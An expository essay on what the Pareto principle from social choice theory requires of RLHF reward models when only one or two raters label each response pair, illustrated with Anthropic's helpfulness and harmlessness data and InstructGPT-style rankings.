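# What the Pareto principle requires of a reward model when one or two raters compare each pair of responses

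## Reward models, raters and three readings of the Pareto principle

A reward model is a function that scores a language model's responses, with higher scores for better responses. Developers fit this function to human judgments and then use it to train the language model, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The judgments come from raters, who read a prompt and two responses and pick the response they prefer. (Some sources call them annotators, labelers or voters.) A label is one rater's recorded choice on one pair, and a preference dataset is a list of labels.

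A reward model gives each response a single score even when raters disagree, so fitting one amounts to combining their preferences. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into a collective decision, offers tests for procedures that do this. The least demanding is the Pareto principle: if everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B. This principle is no longer obvious when each rater has seen only a small fraction of the pairs and only one or two raters have seen any particular pair.

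### How labels become a reward

In a typical round of data collection, the language model produces two responses to a prompt, a rater picks one, and the choice goes into the dataset. Sometimes a rater ranks several responses at once and the developers split the ranking into pairwise labels, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues describe in their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026).

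The developers then fit the reward model to the labels, usually with the Bradley–Terry loss. For each label, let d be the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one. The loss on that label is

log(1 + e^(−d)),

with the natural logarithm, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the total over all labels as small as possible. Behind the formula stands a simple model of choice, in which a rater picks the response with the higher reward with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the gap between the two rewards. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that this model gave to the choice the rater actually made.

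Suppose the reward model currently gives response A a reward of 2 and response B a reward of 1. If a rater picks A, then d = 1 and the loss is log(1 + e^(−1)), about 0.31. If the rater picks B, then d = −1 and the loss is about 1.31, so training will push the two rewards closer together or swap their order. If three raters label the pair and two pick A, the total loss is smallest when A's reward exceeds B's by log 2, about 0.69. At that gap, the model predicts that A wins two times in three. The one label for B narrows the gap, but A still has the higher reward. If all three raters pick A, the total loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap minimizes it.

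The last stage of training amplifies the reward model's mistakes in ordering two responses. Halpern and colleagues give an idealized formula in which the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β sets how strongly training favors higher rewards. With β = 4, a reward gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring response by about seven.

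### The principle for full rankings

Social choice theorists usually assume that every voter ranks every option. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies this assumption to reward models. Each rater ranks all the responses, and if every rater ranks A above B, the output ranking must do the same. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) states the same condition in terms of pairs. A pair is unanimous if the share of raters who rank A above B is exactly 1, and a reward function r satisfies the condition if r(A) > r(B) for every unanimous pair. Other papers call the same idea Pareto optimality, Pareto efficiency or unanimity.

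Suppose three raters rank three responses as A-B-C, A-C-B and B-A-C. They all put A above C, but they disagree about A and B, and about B and C. The Pareto principle therefore requires only that A rank above C. Of the six possible rankings, only the raters' own three meet this requirement. Rankings that satisfy the principle are called admissible orderings, and the principle gives no basis for choosing among them. A rater's full ranking is always admissible, because it agrees with everything the raters unanimously agree on. A procedure that picked one rater and copied that person's ranking would therefore always satisfy the principle.

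This is why the literature calls the principle a minimal requirement. Ge and colleagues point out that every standard voting method satisfies it when voters submit full rankings. For methods that count wins, this is because if everyone ranks A above B, then anyone who ranks B above some third response also ranks A above it, so A wins every comparison that B wins and beats B as well. Halpern and colleagues add that perfect unanimity is unlikely in practice, but they study it because a method that overrides it ignores the strongest possible signal of consensus. Trained reward models can still violate the principle, as Ge and colleagues prove for rewards linear in fixed features.

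### What changes when raters skip pairs

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) describes how preference datasets differ from elections. An election has a few fixed candidates and a fixed set of voters, and theorists often assume that each voter ranks all the candidates. In RLHF, raters compare samples from an endless supply of possible prompts and responses. Each rater sees a small share of the samples, a small share of the raters sees each response, and nothing guarantees which raters judge which responses. The raters also may not represent the wider population. An election produces a winner, while a reward model has to score responses that no rater has read.

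Ge and colleagues' model uses complete rankings, but they acknowledge that in practice developers would get only a few comparisons per person. Developers would then have to infer whether everyone prefers A to B by sampling, or by using a model to predict each rater's full ranking from that person's few answers.

"Everyone prefers A to B" has one meaning when rankings are complete but at least three when they are incomplete, and different versions of the axiom appear under the same name in different papers.

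*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives each rater i a set P_i of the comparisons that rater made and their results. Its Pareto condition covers the comparisons that appear in every rater's set. Under this all-raters reading, the condition applies to a pair only if every rater in the dataset compared it and all gave the same answer.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, also let raters leave pairs out, but their condition applies whenever all the comparisons of A and B "that exist agree". On this observed-labels reading, raters who never saw the pair don't count. If a thousand people worked on the dataset and only one labeled this pair, the reward model must rank the pair as that person did. The reading doesn't cover pairs without labels, because they have no share of agreeing labels to compute.

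The population reading covers everyone the raters represent, including people who rated nothing. Dai and Fleisig define unanimity this way. They treat raters as draws from a population and require the reward to respect any preference that every member holds by more than a chosen margin, even when neither the members nor the responses appeared in the training data. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) gives a similar definition with a weaker requirement. If A ranks above B in every ranking held by a nonzero share of the population, the trained model must give A at least as much probability as B, so a tie is allowed.

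All three readings coincide if the raters are the whole population and each of them labels every pair. Halpern and colleagues assume this in their section on unanimity, where the learner sees every annotator's choice on every pair. The assumption is reasonable for proving that a training method fails, because missing labels can't then explain the failure. But it also avoids the question of what counts as unanimity when most of the labels are missing.

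### A case where the readings disagree

Suppose three raters compare pairs drawn from three responses, A, B and C, to one prompt. A fourth person belongs to the population the developers care about, but nobody asked her. The table shows in brackets the answers people would have given to comparisons they never made.

| Pair | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Person never asked | All-raters reading | Observed-labels reading | Population reading |
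|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | A | A | (B) | A above B | A above B | no requirement |
| B or C | B | B | (C) | (B) | no requirement | B above C | no requirement |
| A or C | (A) | (A) | (A) | (A) | no requirement | no requirement | A above C |

Each person in the table has a coherent ranking: A-B-C for raters 1 and 2, A-C-B for rater 3, and B-A-C for the fourth person. Each of the three readings still gives a different set of requirements.

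The observed-labels reading requires A above B and B above C, so it allows only the ordering A-B-C. Because rewards are numbers, A must then also rank above C, although nobody labeled that pair. The all-raters reading requires only A above B, so it allows A-B-C, A-C-B and C-A-B. It allows C-A-B even though both labels involving C favored the other response. The population reading requires only A above C. It allows B-A-C, even though all three labels on A and B favored A, because one person outside the dataset would have objected to ranking A above B.

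The all-raters reading is fragile because a requirement can disappear when one rater doesn't compare a pair, even if no rater's preferences change. In the table, P_1 and P_2 each contain "A over B" and "B over C", while P_3 contains only "A over B", so the intersection contains only "A over B". If the developers had shown rater 3 the pair A and C instead of A and B, P_3 would contain only "A over C". The intersection would then be empty, and every ranking of the three responses would be admissible, even though raters 1 and 2 both preferred A to B.

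Adding raters makes this worse, because each new rater's set of labels can shrink the intersection but not enlarge it. If 50 raters each label nine pairs in ten, chosen independently, the chance that all 50 labeled a given pair is 0.9 to the power 50, or about half a percent. If no pair in a dataset has a label from every rater, the intersection is empty, and a reward model that reversed every label would satisfy the condition.

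Hollender and Kraiczy's voters are mostly principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, rather than people. Developers can apply each principle to every pair, and Hollender and Kraiczy name complete comparisons as a natural special case of their set-up. With three principles and complete coverage, the intersection is the right object to use. The formula becomes a problem when someone applies it to a crowd of human raters who divided the pairs among themselves.

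The observed-labels reading has the opposite weakness, because it gives a single label the same force as a thousand unanimous ones. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia considered a rule of this form in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (2020), under which A must not score below B if some label favors A and none favors B. They rejected it as "too restrictive", because labels can form a cycle, and the rule then forces every response in the cycle to tie. They instead used the raters' underlying utilities, which the labels only sample. If every rater's utility for A exceeds their utility for B, the fitted reward should rank A higher.

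Their official definition expresses this in counts. It applies to A and B if A beats B more often than B beats A and if, against every other response, A wins more often than B does and loses less often. When all the raters truly prefer A and each answers many questions about all the pairs, the counts will very probably meet these conditions. In the table above, the definition has no effect. It doesn't apply even to A and B, where three raters agree, because B has two wins against C and nobody compared A with C. So the definition, which was built for dense data, does not apply when data is sparse, much like the all-raters reading, though for a different reason.

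The population reading is probably closest to what people mean when they say that a model should respect what everyone wants, but labels can never confirm that a population is unanimous. A single honest label for B shows that the population isn't unanimous for A, while agreement among a few raters proves very little. If three quarters of the population prefer B, two raters drawn at random will still both pick A about one time in sixteen. Unanimity in a large population is also easily broken. Under the definition in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, the requirement no longer applies if even one person in a million holds a dissenting ranking.

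### Strong Pareto, and why a skipped pair is not a tie

The observed-labels reading could be defended using the older distinction between weak and strong Pareto. The principle as stated so far is weak Pareto, which requires A to rank above B if everyone strictly prefers A to B. Strong Pareto requires this even if some people are indifferent, as long as at least one person strictly prefers A and nobody prefers B. Wikipedia's article *Pareto efficiency* similarly describes a Pareto improvement as a change in which "some agents will gain, and no agents will lose".

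Suppose one rater prefers A to B, and two others have read both responses and find them equally good. Weak Pareto requires nothing here, since two of the raters have no strict preference. Strong Pareto requires A to rank above B. It is the stronger axiom because it applies to more pairs and so rules out more orderings. If no rater is ever indifferent, the two forms are equivalent. Most formal work on reward models assumes no indifference. Xiao and colleagues, for instance, leave ties out of their model for simplicity.

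If we treat each rater who skipped a pair as indifferent about it, strong Pareto requires A to rank above B whenever at least one label favors A over B and none favors B over A. This is exactly the observed-labels reading. Assuming indifference therefore lets someone present a rule about only the collected labels as an axiom about all raters.

A missing label doesn't mean that a rater is indifferent. An indifferent rater has read both responses and judged them equally good. A rater who didn't label a pair usually never saw it, because the developers didn't show it to them, and that isn't evidence of what the rater thinks. Rater 3 in the table, who didn't label B and C, would have picked C. Treating the missing label as a tie would count Rater 3 as accepting a ranking of B above C, when they would object to it.

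Treating a missing comparison as indifference can also attribute inconsistent preferences to raters. Rater 1 chose A over B and B over C but never compared A with C. If rater 1 were indifferent between A and C, these preferences couldn't fit a consistent ranking. It is more sensible to guess that rater 1 prefers A to C.

A tie and a blank also affect training differently, because a tie is evidence that the responses are close and a blank is no evidence either way. Halpern and colleagues note that a tie can be counted as half a win for each side. On B and C, two labels for B and one recorded tie would then give B two and a half wins out of three, and minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss on that pair alone would give a reward gap of log 5, about 1.6. With two labels for B and one blank, B has two wins out of two, and minimizing the same loss would widen the gap without limit.

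The observed-labels reading is still useful. Xiao and colleagues leave raters who didn't compare a pair out of their definition, but don't claim that those raters are indifferent. Under this reading, the principle requires the reward model to be faithful to a dataset, which anyone with the labels and the model can check. Mere fidelity to the dataset doesn't show that the reward model respects everyone's preferences.

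### Raters per pair and pairs per rater

Raters per pair (the number of people who labeled a given pair) is easy to confuse with pairs per rater (the number of pairs a given person labeled). Either can be one while the other is large, and the two cases have very different consequences for the Pareto principle. The next table distributes twelve labels in four ways. Every pair belongs to a different prompt, so no two requirements can clash.

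| How twelve labels arise | Raters per pair | Pairs per rater | Requirements, all-raters reading | Requirements, observed-labels reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person labels twelve pairs | 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Two people label the same six pairs | 2 | 6 | up to 6 | up to 6 |
| Twelve people label one pair | 12 | 1 | up to 1 | up to 1 |
| Twelve people label a different pair each | 1 | 1 | 0 | 12 |

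The top and bottom rows both have one rater per pair. If one person rated every pair, that person is the only rater, so both readings require the reward model to match that person's labels. If twelve people split the work, the all-raters reading imposes no requirements, while the observed-labels reading still imposes twelve, each based on a different rater's label. Knowing that a dataset has "one rater per pair" is therefore not enough to tell whether the all-raters reading constrains the model completely or not at all.

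Xiao and colleagues assume in their analysis that exactly one labeler compares each pair of responses. They make this assumption because a second labeler on every comparison would roughly double the cost of annotation. The labeler may change from pair to pair, and one labeler may compare any number of pairs.

Other theoretical work limits how many pairs each rater compares. Halpern and colleagues report results for raters who each compare only one pair. If the labels on two responses split evenly, the whole population may be indifferent and choosing at random, or half of it may strongly prefer each response. One answer per person can't distinguish these cases, however many people answer. Two answers per person can, under some mild conditions on how preferences are structured, because they show which opinions go together. Asking a second person about the same pair wouldn't show that, but it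 would show whether the two raters disagree, which further questions to the first rater can't.

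## One rater and one pair per prompt: Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data

A widely used dataset that Anthropic built in 2022 fits the assumption that exactly one person labels each pair. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic paid crowdworkers to chat with its language models. A crowdworker typed a message, saw two possible replies and picked one, and the conversation continued from that reply. For the helpfulness data, crowdworkers asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into behaving badly and picked the more harmful reply, so the reward should be higher for the other reply.

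One person, the crowdworker holding the conversation, judged each pair. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, describes the same data as pairs of responses that "a crowdworker" then labels. To check quality, Anthropic also tried asking crowdworkers to rate the comparisons in each other's conversations. This didn't work well, partly because people who raised harder topics tended to get lower agreement scores.

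The dataset also has one pair per prompt. The prompt for a comparison is the whole conversation up to that point, so it changes at every turn. A typical conversation contains about four comparisons, and so about four prompts with two responses each.

Anthropic collected about 162,000 comparisons in three batches. The first has 44,000 for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness, the second has 52,000 for helpfulness and 2,000 for harmlessness, and the third has 22,000 for helpfulness only. Crowdworkers could indicate how strongly they preferred a reply, and Anthropic left out the weakest preferences, so the data contains no ties.

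Anthropic's researchers also judged about 320 of the pairs. They agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor (coin flips would give 50%). The researchers suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model also did several points worse on it than on the full test set. The 63% is the agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, so we can't infer from it how often two crowdworkers would have agreed.

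### Whether newer datasets still use one label

Preference datasets differ in how many people label each pair. Xiao and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a comparison usually has at most one labeler. *ResponseRank* (2025) takes a dataset with four labels per pair and keeps one at random for training, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed several labels per pair for its experiments, and notes that open datasets with diverse annotators may give each annotator a separate set of responses to rate. *MER 2026* (2026), a benchmark on recognizing emotion in video, has 2,096 training pairs with one annotator each and 574 pairs from an older set with majority votes. Its pairs are descriptions of videos, so it is only loosely comparable to the chat datasets.

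Other recent projects collect more labels per pair. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) required three to five independent annotators for every sample and excluded samples with large disagreements from reward-model training. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI agents handle private information, has 3,516 annotations on 1,350 response pairs, or about 2.6 per pair.

The 2022 data is also still in use. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the dataset, found that developers had used it to train more than 200 models. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) trains on a mixture of eight datasets, in which 115,396 pairs, about one in seven, come from Anthropic's helpfulness data. None of these papers covers leading developers' private datasets, so they can't show how common single labels are in those datasets.

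Single labels may become more common if developers collect them from ordinary users. *Users as Annotators* (2025) considers having the person who wrote the prompt compare two responses. Prompts now cover topics that hired annotators may know nothing about, and the user may be a better judge. But users have no particular reason to label carefully and may click at random, so the paper proposes estimating the quality of each user's labels from their history.

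### One permitted ordering out of 2^N

Each of the 162,000 pairs has only one label, so the labels on a pair always agree. On the observed-labels reading, the reward model must therefore give the chosen response a strictly higher reward in every pair. On the all-raters reading, the Pareto principle does not constrain the reward model, because no pair was labeled by every crowdworker.

Each pair has two possible strict orderings, so N separate pairs have 2^N combinations. The observed-labels reading permits only one of them, whether there are three pairs and eight combinations or 162,000 pairs and a number of combinations with nearly 49,000 digits. The permitted combination is always achievable, because no response belongs to two pairs and so the labels can't form a cycle.

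Here the Pareto principle determines the order of every labeled pair and nothing else, which is odd for a principle that the literature calls minimal. In the earlier example, where three people ranked three responses, it allowed half of the possible rankings. With this dataset, two reward models could both reproduce all 162,000 labels and still rank responses differently on every new prompt.

Full compliance with the observed-labels reading means 100% training accuracy, with the reward model scoring the chosen response higher in every training pair. Each pair it misorders or ties violates one requirement. A lookup table could comply fully by storing the chosen responses and giving them a reward of 1 and everything else 0. It would be useless for training a language model, because it would give nearly every new response the same score.

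The lookup table would also store the raters' mistakes. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check many facts. They found that the crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work. Under the observed-labels reading, the reward model must rank the response with the made-up address higher whenever a crowdworker preferred it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that a labeler may reward a confident but wrong answer.

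### A thousand pairs with a 70% majority

Suppose developers collect 1,000 separate pairs, and on every pair 70% of the population prefers one of the responses. If the developers draw one rater at random for each pair, about 300 of the labels will go against the majority, give or take 15 or so. The table compares a reward model that always follows the majority with one that complies fully by always following the label.

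| | Follows the majority | Follows the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | about 70% | 100% |
| Requirements broken, observed-labels reading | about 300 | 0 |
| Requirements broken, population reading | 0 | 0 |
| Pairs ordered against the majority | 0 | about 300 |
| Chance of agreeing with a new rater on one of these pairs | 70% | 58% |

Under the population reading, the Pareto principle requires nothing here, because 30% of people dissent on every pair. The last row is 0.7 for the first model. For the second it is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, the chance that the old rater and a new one make the same choice. So the second model, which has the perfect Pareto record, predicts people's preferences less accurately than the first, even on the pairs it memorized.

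Real reward models look much more like the first column. For the helpfulness data, Bai and colleagues fitted the formula

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10^11) + 0.015 log(D/80,000),

where P is the number of parameters in the reward model and D is the number of comparisons. Their largest model had 52 billion parameters, which gives about 72% at 80,000 comparisons. If the logarithm is the natural one, doubling the data adds about one percentage point. These are results from 2022, and they describe pairs that the model hadn't trained on. Accuracy on the training pairs may have been somewhat higher. But if a reward model matched 72% of the 96,000 helpfulness labels in the first two batches, it would break about 27,000 requirements.

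More recently, *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) ran an independent reward model over several preference datasets and found that its judgments often conflicted with the labels in two of them, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. The comparison is inexact because GPT-4 supplied the UltraFeedback ratings and the HelpSteer labels came from averaged scores. A developer who treated those labels as binding would still have to count every conflict as a Pareto violation.

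An accuracy of 72% doesn't by itself show that a reward model predicts the majority preference. Some of its errors could come from pairs where the rater disagreed with the majority, and others from pairs where the model ranked the responses wrongly. With only one label per pair, we can't tell these errors apart.

### What a lone label does to the reward gap

The Pareto principle constrains only the order of the two rewards, so a gap of 0.01 in the right direction satisfies it as well as a gap of 10. The Bradley–Terry loss also depends on the size of the gap. When a pair has only one label, the slope of the loss with respect to the gap d is −1/(1 + e^d), which is always negative, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows and never reaches a minimum. The loss is about 0.69 at d = 0, 0.007 at d = 5 and 0.00005 at d = 10. If the two rewards could move freely, ordinary gradient descent would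 keep widening the gap, but more and more slowly. In the long run, each doubling of the training time would add about 0.7 to the gap.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) show in *Iterative Data Smoothing* how much harm this can do. They take three responses with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Raters compare the first with the second 1,000 times, and the first with the third only once. The thousand comparisons give a good estimate of the first gap. The single comparison favors the first response with probability 0.73 and the third with probability 0.27, and the fitted gap is infinite either way. When the third response wins, its fitted reward is infinitely far above the first's, and a language model trained hard on these rewards would learn to give one of the worst answers.

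The same thing happens in direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model. In DPO, a response's implicit reward depends on how much more probable training has made it. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, assume that no response appears in two pairs and that each response has its own free parameter. They prove that minimizing the DPO loss then drives the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one to infinity. The DPO setting meant to keep the language model close to its starting point only slows this down. They argue that these assumptions are less artificial than they look, since real datasets often have only one or a few labels per pair and language models have billions of parameters.

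In practice the gaps stay finite for several reasons, including a penalty on large gaps and early stopping. If training adds 0.05d² to the loss of a lone label, where d is the gap, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 1.6. Anthropic trained for only one pass over its data, to limit overfitting. Neither method needs to change the order of the two responses, so in principle a reward model could be trained with both and still rank every pair as its label does.

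Parameters shared across prompts are different, because they can reverse the order. Suppose a reward model has a single adjustable number w, and the reward of a response is w times its politeness. On each of four prompts, one response is a unit more polite than the other. Three raters pick the politer response and the fourth picks the blunter one. The total loss is

3 log(1 + e^(−w)) + log(1 + e^w),

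which is smallest at w = log 3, or about 1.1. The fourth label keeps the gap finite, and the reward model breaks it. Had all four raters picked the politer response, w would have grown without limit.

The example generalizes. If a reward model reproduced every label with finite gaps, doubling all its rewards would double every gap and lower the loss, so it couldn't have been at the minimum. A reward model that can rescale its rewards and exactly minimizes the plain loss at finite values, with no penalty or early stopping, must therefore fail to reproduce at least one label.

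Reward models have to share parameters anyway. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that a typical dataset has N/2 comparisons for N responses, while estimating N unrelated scores takes at least on the order of N log N. Those comparisons must also link the responses together, which separate pairs don't do. A reward model instead computes the reward from features of the text, so a label on one prompt affects the scores on others. It can therefore score responses that nobody has rated, but it can also rank a pair opposite to its rater's label when that label doesn't fit the general pattern.

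Anthropic's results suggest that its reward models learned to expect some labels to favor the lower-scored response. On held-out helpfulness data, Bai and colleagues found that the size of the reward gap accurately predicted how often labels favored the higher-scored response. When such a model scores one response 1 point above the other, it predicts that about 27% of labels will favor the lower-scored one. A model that reproduced every label with a large gap would be treating each label as nearly certain.

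### The assigned rater as a dictator

In social choice theory, a dictator is a voter whose preferences the collective ranking follows whatever anyone else prefers. On the observed-labels reading, each crowdworker is a dictator over the pairs from their own conversations. If a million people would prefer B to A, and the one crowdworker who saw the pair picked A, the reward model must rank A above B. (A person with this power over a particular pair is "decisive" for it, the idea behind Amartya Sen's theorem on individual rights.)

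When only one person votes, the Pareto principle lets that person force an ordering that nobody else can block. The principle gives no individual that power when everybody votes, and anyone can then block an ordering by dissenting.

The requirements also depend on which rater got which pair. Suppose the developers in the 1,000-pair example relabel the same pairs with new raters drawn from the same population. Each new label would contradict the old one with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%, so about 420 of the requirements would reverse even though nobody had changed their mind. A rule that is supposed to express what everyone wants shouldn't be this sensitive to how raters are assigned.

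Letting one rater decide each pair is a fair lottery only if developers draw raters at random. A 30% minority then decides about 30% of the pairs, whereas under majority rule it might decide none. Anthropic instead recruited its raters from two online labor markets, Mechanical Turk and Upwork, and preferred people who wrote well and had interesting conversations. When it first selected workers to keep, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. If that share had held for the whole dataset, each would have decided about 6,500 pairs on average.

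A better defense is that the crowdworker who typed the request knows best what would have helped. This is plausible for a request such as "make this email friendlier", but less so for a factual question, where the person asking may be the least able to spot a wrong answer. The developers also use the label to train a model that will answer everyone else, not just that crowdworker.

### The reply that labels are only evidence

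Many researchers would say that this misunderstands what labels are for. If there is a shared standard of quality and each label is a noisy measurement of it, a good reward model should disagree with some labels, just as a line fitted to noisy measurements misses some points. In that case, the Pareto principle shouldn't apply to raw labels at all.

Sun and colleagues spell out the assumptions that would justify this. Each response has a true reward r, the same for everybody. Rater i adds a personal bias b_i to each response, and picks A over B if

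r(A) + b_i(A) > r(B) + b_i(B).

If the differences between the biases have a logistic distribution, the Bradley–Terry formula follows, and a true gap of 0.85 produces a 70% majority. If every pair in the 1,000-pair example has this gap, the true reward disagrees with about 300 of the labels, and a reward model that agreed with every label would rank about 300 pairs incorrectly.

Bai and colleagues hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth as much as a smaller dataset with stricter checks. They seem to have expected errors to average out over many labels, which can't happen if the reward model must follow every label.

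Some evidence suggests that labels are noisy even as records of one person's opinion. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, asked ten participants to judge the same pairs again after three days, without showing them their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in 17 of the 29 where they had originally found one response only slightly better. This is a small sample from a different task, but 68% is not much higher than the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers. At least some of the apparent disagreement between people is probably due to individuals judging inconsistently.

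Disagreement between raters is probably not all error. Anthropic let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" largely as they saw fit, so two careful people could apply different standards and both label correctly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that the Bradley–Terry model assumes a hidden reward behind the labels without claiming that human values really take this form. With one label per pair, the data can't show whether a surprising choice was a slip or a minority opinion. A second rater's label would at least reveal some of the disagreements.

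Developers can also treat labels as evidence without assuming a shared standard, by reading them as survey answers. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) assume that people have different utilities, each a weighted sum of a response's features. They prove that one comparison from each of many randomly drawn people is enough to estimate the average utility, if developers can choose which comparisons to ask about. If everyone's utility is higher for A than for B, the average utility is too. A reward equal to the average utility would therefore satisfy the population reading, even though it would contradict many of the labels used to estimate it.

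## One rater per pair, several responses per prompt: InstructGPT-style rankings

In Anthropic's data each response belongs to a single pair, so the labels can't form a cycle. Cycles become possible when raters compare three or more responses to the same prompt, as they did for OpenAI's InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the procedure. A labeler ranked between four and nine responses to one prompt from best to worst, and OpenAI split the ranking into pairs. K responses make K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so a ranking of four gives 6 labels and a ranking of nine gives 36. The training data covered about 33,000 prompts, so it contained roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before OpenAI dropped the ties.

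About 40 contractors first scored each response from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained violent content. They then ranked all the responses to the prompt, and OpenAI encouraged ties between responses of similar quality. OpenAI had chosen the contractors partly for how often they agreed with its own researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75% on comparisons.

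### What one person's ranking requires

If one labeler ranks all the responses to a prompt, the observed-labels reading requires the reward model to reproduce that person's ranking. It allows only one of the 24 possible orderings of four responses, or one of the 362,880 orderings of nine. If the labeler instead puts A first, ties B with C and puts D last, five of the six pairwise labels remain, and the reward model may order B and C either way. The all-raters reading requires nothing unless all 40 or so contractors ranked the same responses.

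The 36 labels from a ranking of nine responses are far from independent. A labeler who misreads the best response and puts it last reverses eight of them. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together for training, this correlation made the reward model overfit in a single pass over the data, because each response could appear in as many as eight separate updates. OpenAI fixed this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example. It also divided the loss by the number of pairs, so a prompt with nine responses counts about as much as a prompt with four, even though it creates six times as many Pareto requirements.

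The Bradley–Terry loss allows a reward model to meet these requirements. A label contributes at least log 2 (about 0.69) to the loss whenever the chosen response doesn't have the higher reward. So if the loss on a prompt, summed over its labels and not averaged, is below log 2, the reward model agrees with every label on that prompt. When the labels come from a ranking and each response's reward can be set independently, training can bring this sum arbitrarily close to zero by putting the rewards in the ranking's order and widening the gaps between them.

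Real reward models share parameters across prompts, and OpenAI's were about as far from full compliance as Anthropic's. In one experiment, OpenAI divided its labelers into five groups and trained on four groups at a time. The resulting reward models predicted 72.4% of the preferences of labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of those in the remaining group. The labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If that rate applies to a ranking of nine responses, a second labeler would reverse about 10 of the 36 pairs. The Pareto principle, read this way, would then require a noticeably different ranking.

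### Cycles when raters divide the pairs

Developers could also hand out the pairs one at a time, so that different raters compare different pairs of responses to the same prompt. The labels can then form a cycle even if every rater is coherent. Suppose one rater ranks three responses A-B-C, another B-C-A and another C-A-B. If the first compares A and B, the second B and C, and the third C and A, the labels are A over B, B over C and C over A. No reward function can agree with all three labels, because A's reward would have to be higher than itself.

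We can work out how often this happens if every label is a coin flip. There are 2^(K(K−1)/2) equally likely sets of labels on K responses. Each of the K! rankings matches exactly one of these sets, and a set without a cycle always matches some ranking. The chance of no cycle is therefore

K! / 2^(K(K−1)/2).

For three responses this is 6/8, or 75%, and for four it is 24/64, or 37.5%. The same formula applies if each pair goes to a different rater and the raters' rankings are independent and random.

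Real raters agree more than that. Suppose the responses have a shared ranking and each label independently matches it with probability 0.836. Two labelers then agree on a pair with probability 0.836² + 0.164², or about 72.6%, the rate OpenAI measured. The table gives the chance of no cycle under both assumptions.

| Responses | Pairs | Coin-flip labels | Labels with 72.6% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
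| 3 | 3 | 75% | 86% |
| 4 | 6 | 37.5% | 63% |
| 5 | 10 | 12% | 38% |
| 6 | 15 | 2% | 19% |
| 9 | 36 | 0.0005% | 0.9% |

The last column is probably too pessimistic, since raters tend to disagree about responses of similar quality, and swapping two neighbors in a ranking doesn't create a cycle. Still, if OpenAI had divided the pairs in each nine-response set among raters, a large share of the sets would probably have contained cycles.

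### Why the fitted rewards follow the number of wins

Xiao and colleagues studied the Bradley–Terry loss on such labels. They assume exactly one labeler per pair (Assumption 3.1), which allows even a single labeler's choices to form a cycle.

They motivate the assumption with OpenAI's description of ranking four to nine responses, and add that, to their knowledge, labelers didn't have to give a strict ranking. They are right, since OpenAI encouraged ties. But a labeler who puts responses in order, with or without ties, can't place A above B, B above C and C above A, so cycles can't occur as long as one labeler ranks each set. Dropping the ties also leaves some pairs with no label, while the assumption gives every pair exactly one. And since OpenAI measured how often its labelers agreed, more than one labeler must have ranked at least some of the responses. The assumption better describes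 a project that hands out pairs one at a time.

Under the assumption, the fitted rewards depend only on how many comparisons each response won. To see why, let w_i be the number of wins of response i and r_i its reward. When the loss is at its minimum, the number of wins that the model predicts for each response equals the number it actually had:

w_i = sum over all other responses k of 1/(1 + e^(−(r_i − r_k))).

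Adding 1/2 to both sides, as if each response had also been compared with itself and tied, makes the right-hand side the same increasing function of r_i for every response. A response with more wins must therefore have a higher reward, and responses with the same number of wins must have equal rewards. Xiao and colleagues state this as a lemma and point out that ranking options by their pairwise majority wins is a voting method called the Copeland rule.

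It follows from the lemma that the fitted rewards satisfy pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency (their Theorem 3.3). Pairwise majority consistency means that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rewards must produce that ranking. The responses then have K − 1, K − 2 and so on down to 0 wins, so counting wins recovers the ranking. Condorcet consistency means that if one response beats every other response by a majority, it must get the highest reward. That response has K − 1 wins, and no other response can have as many.

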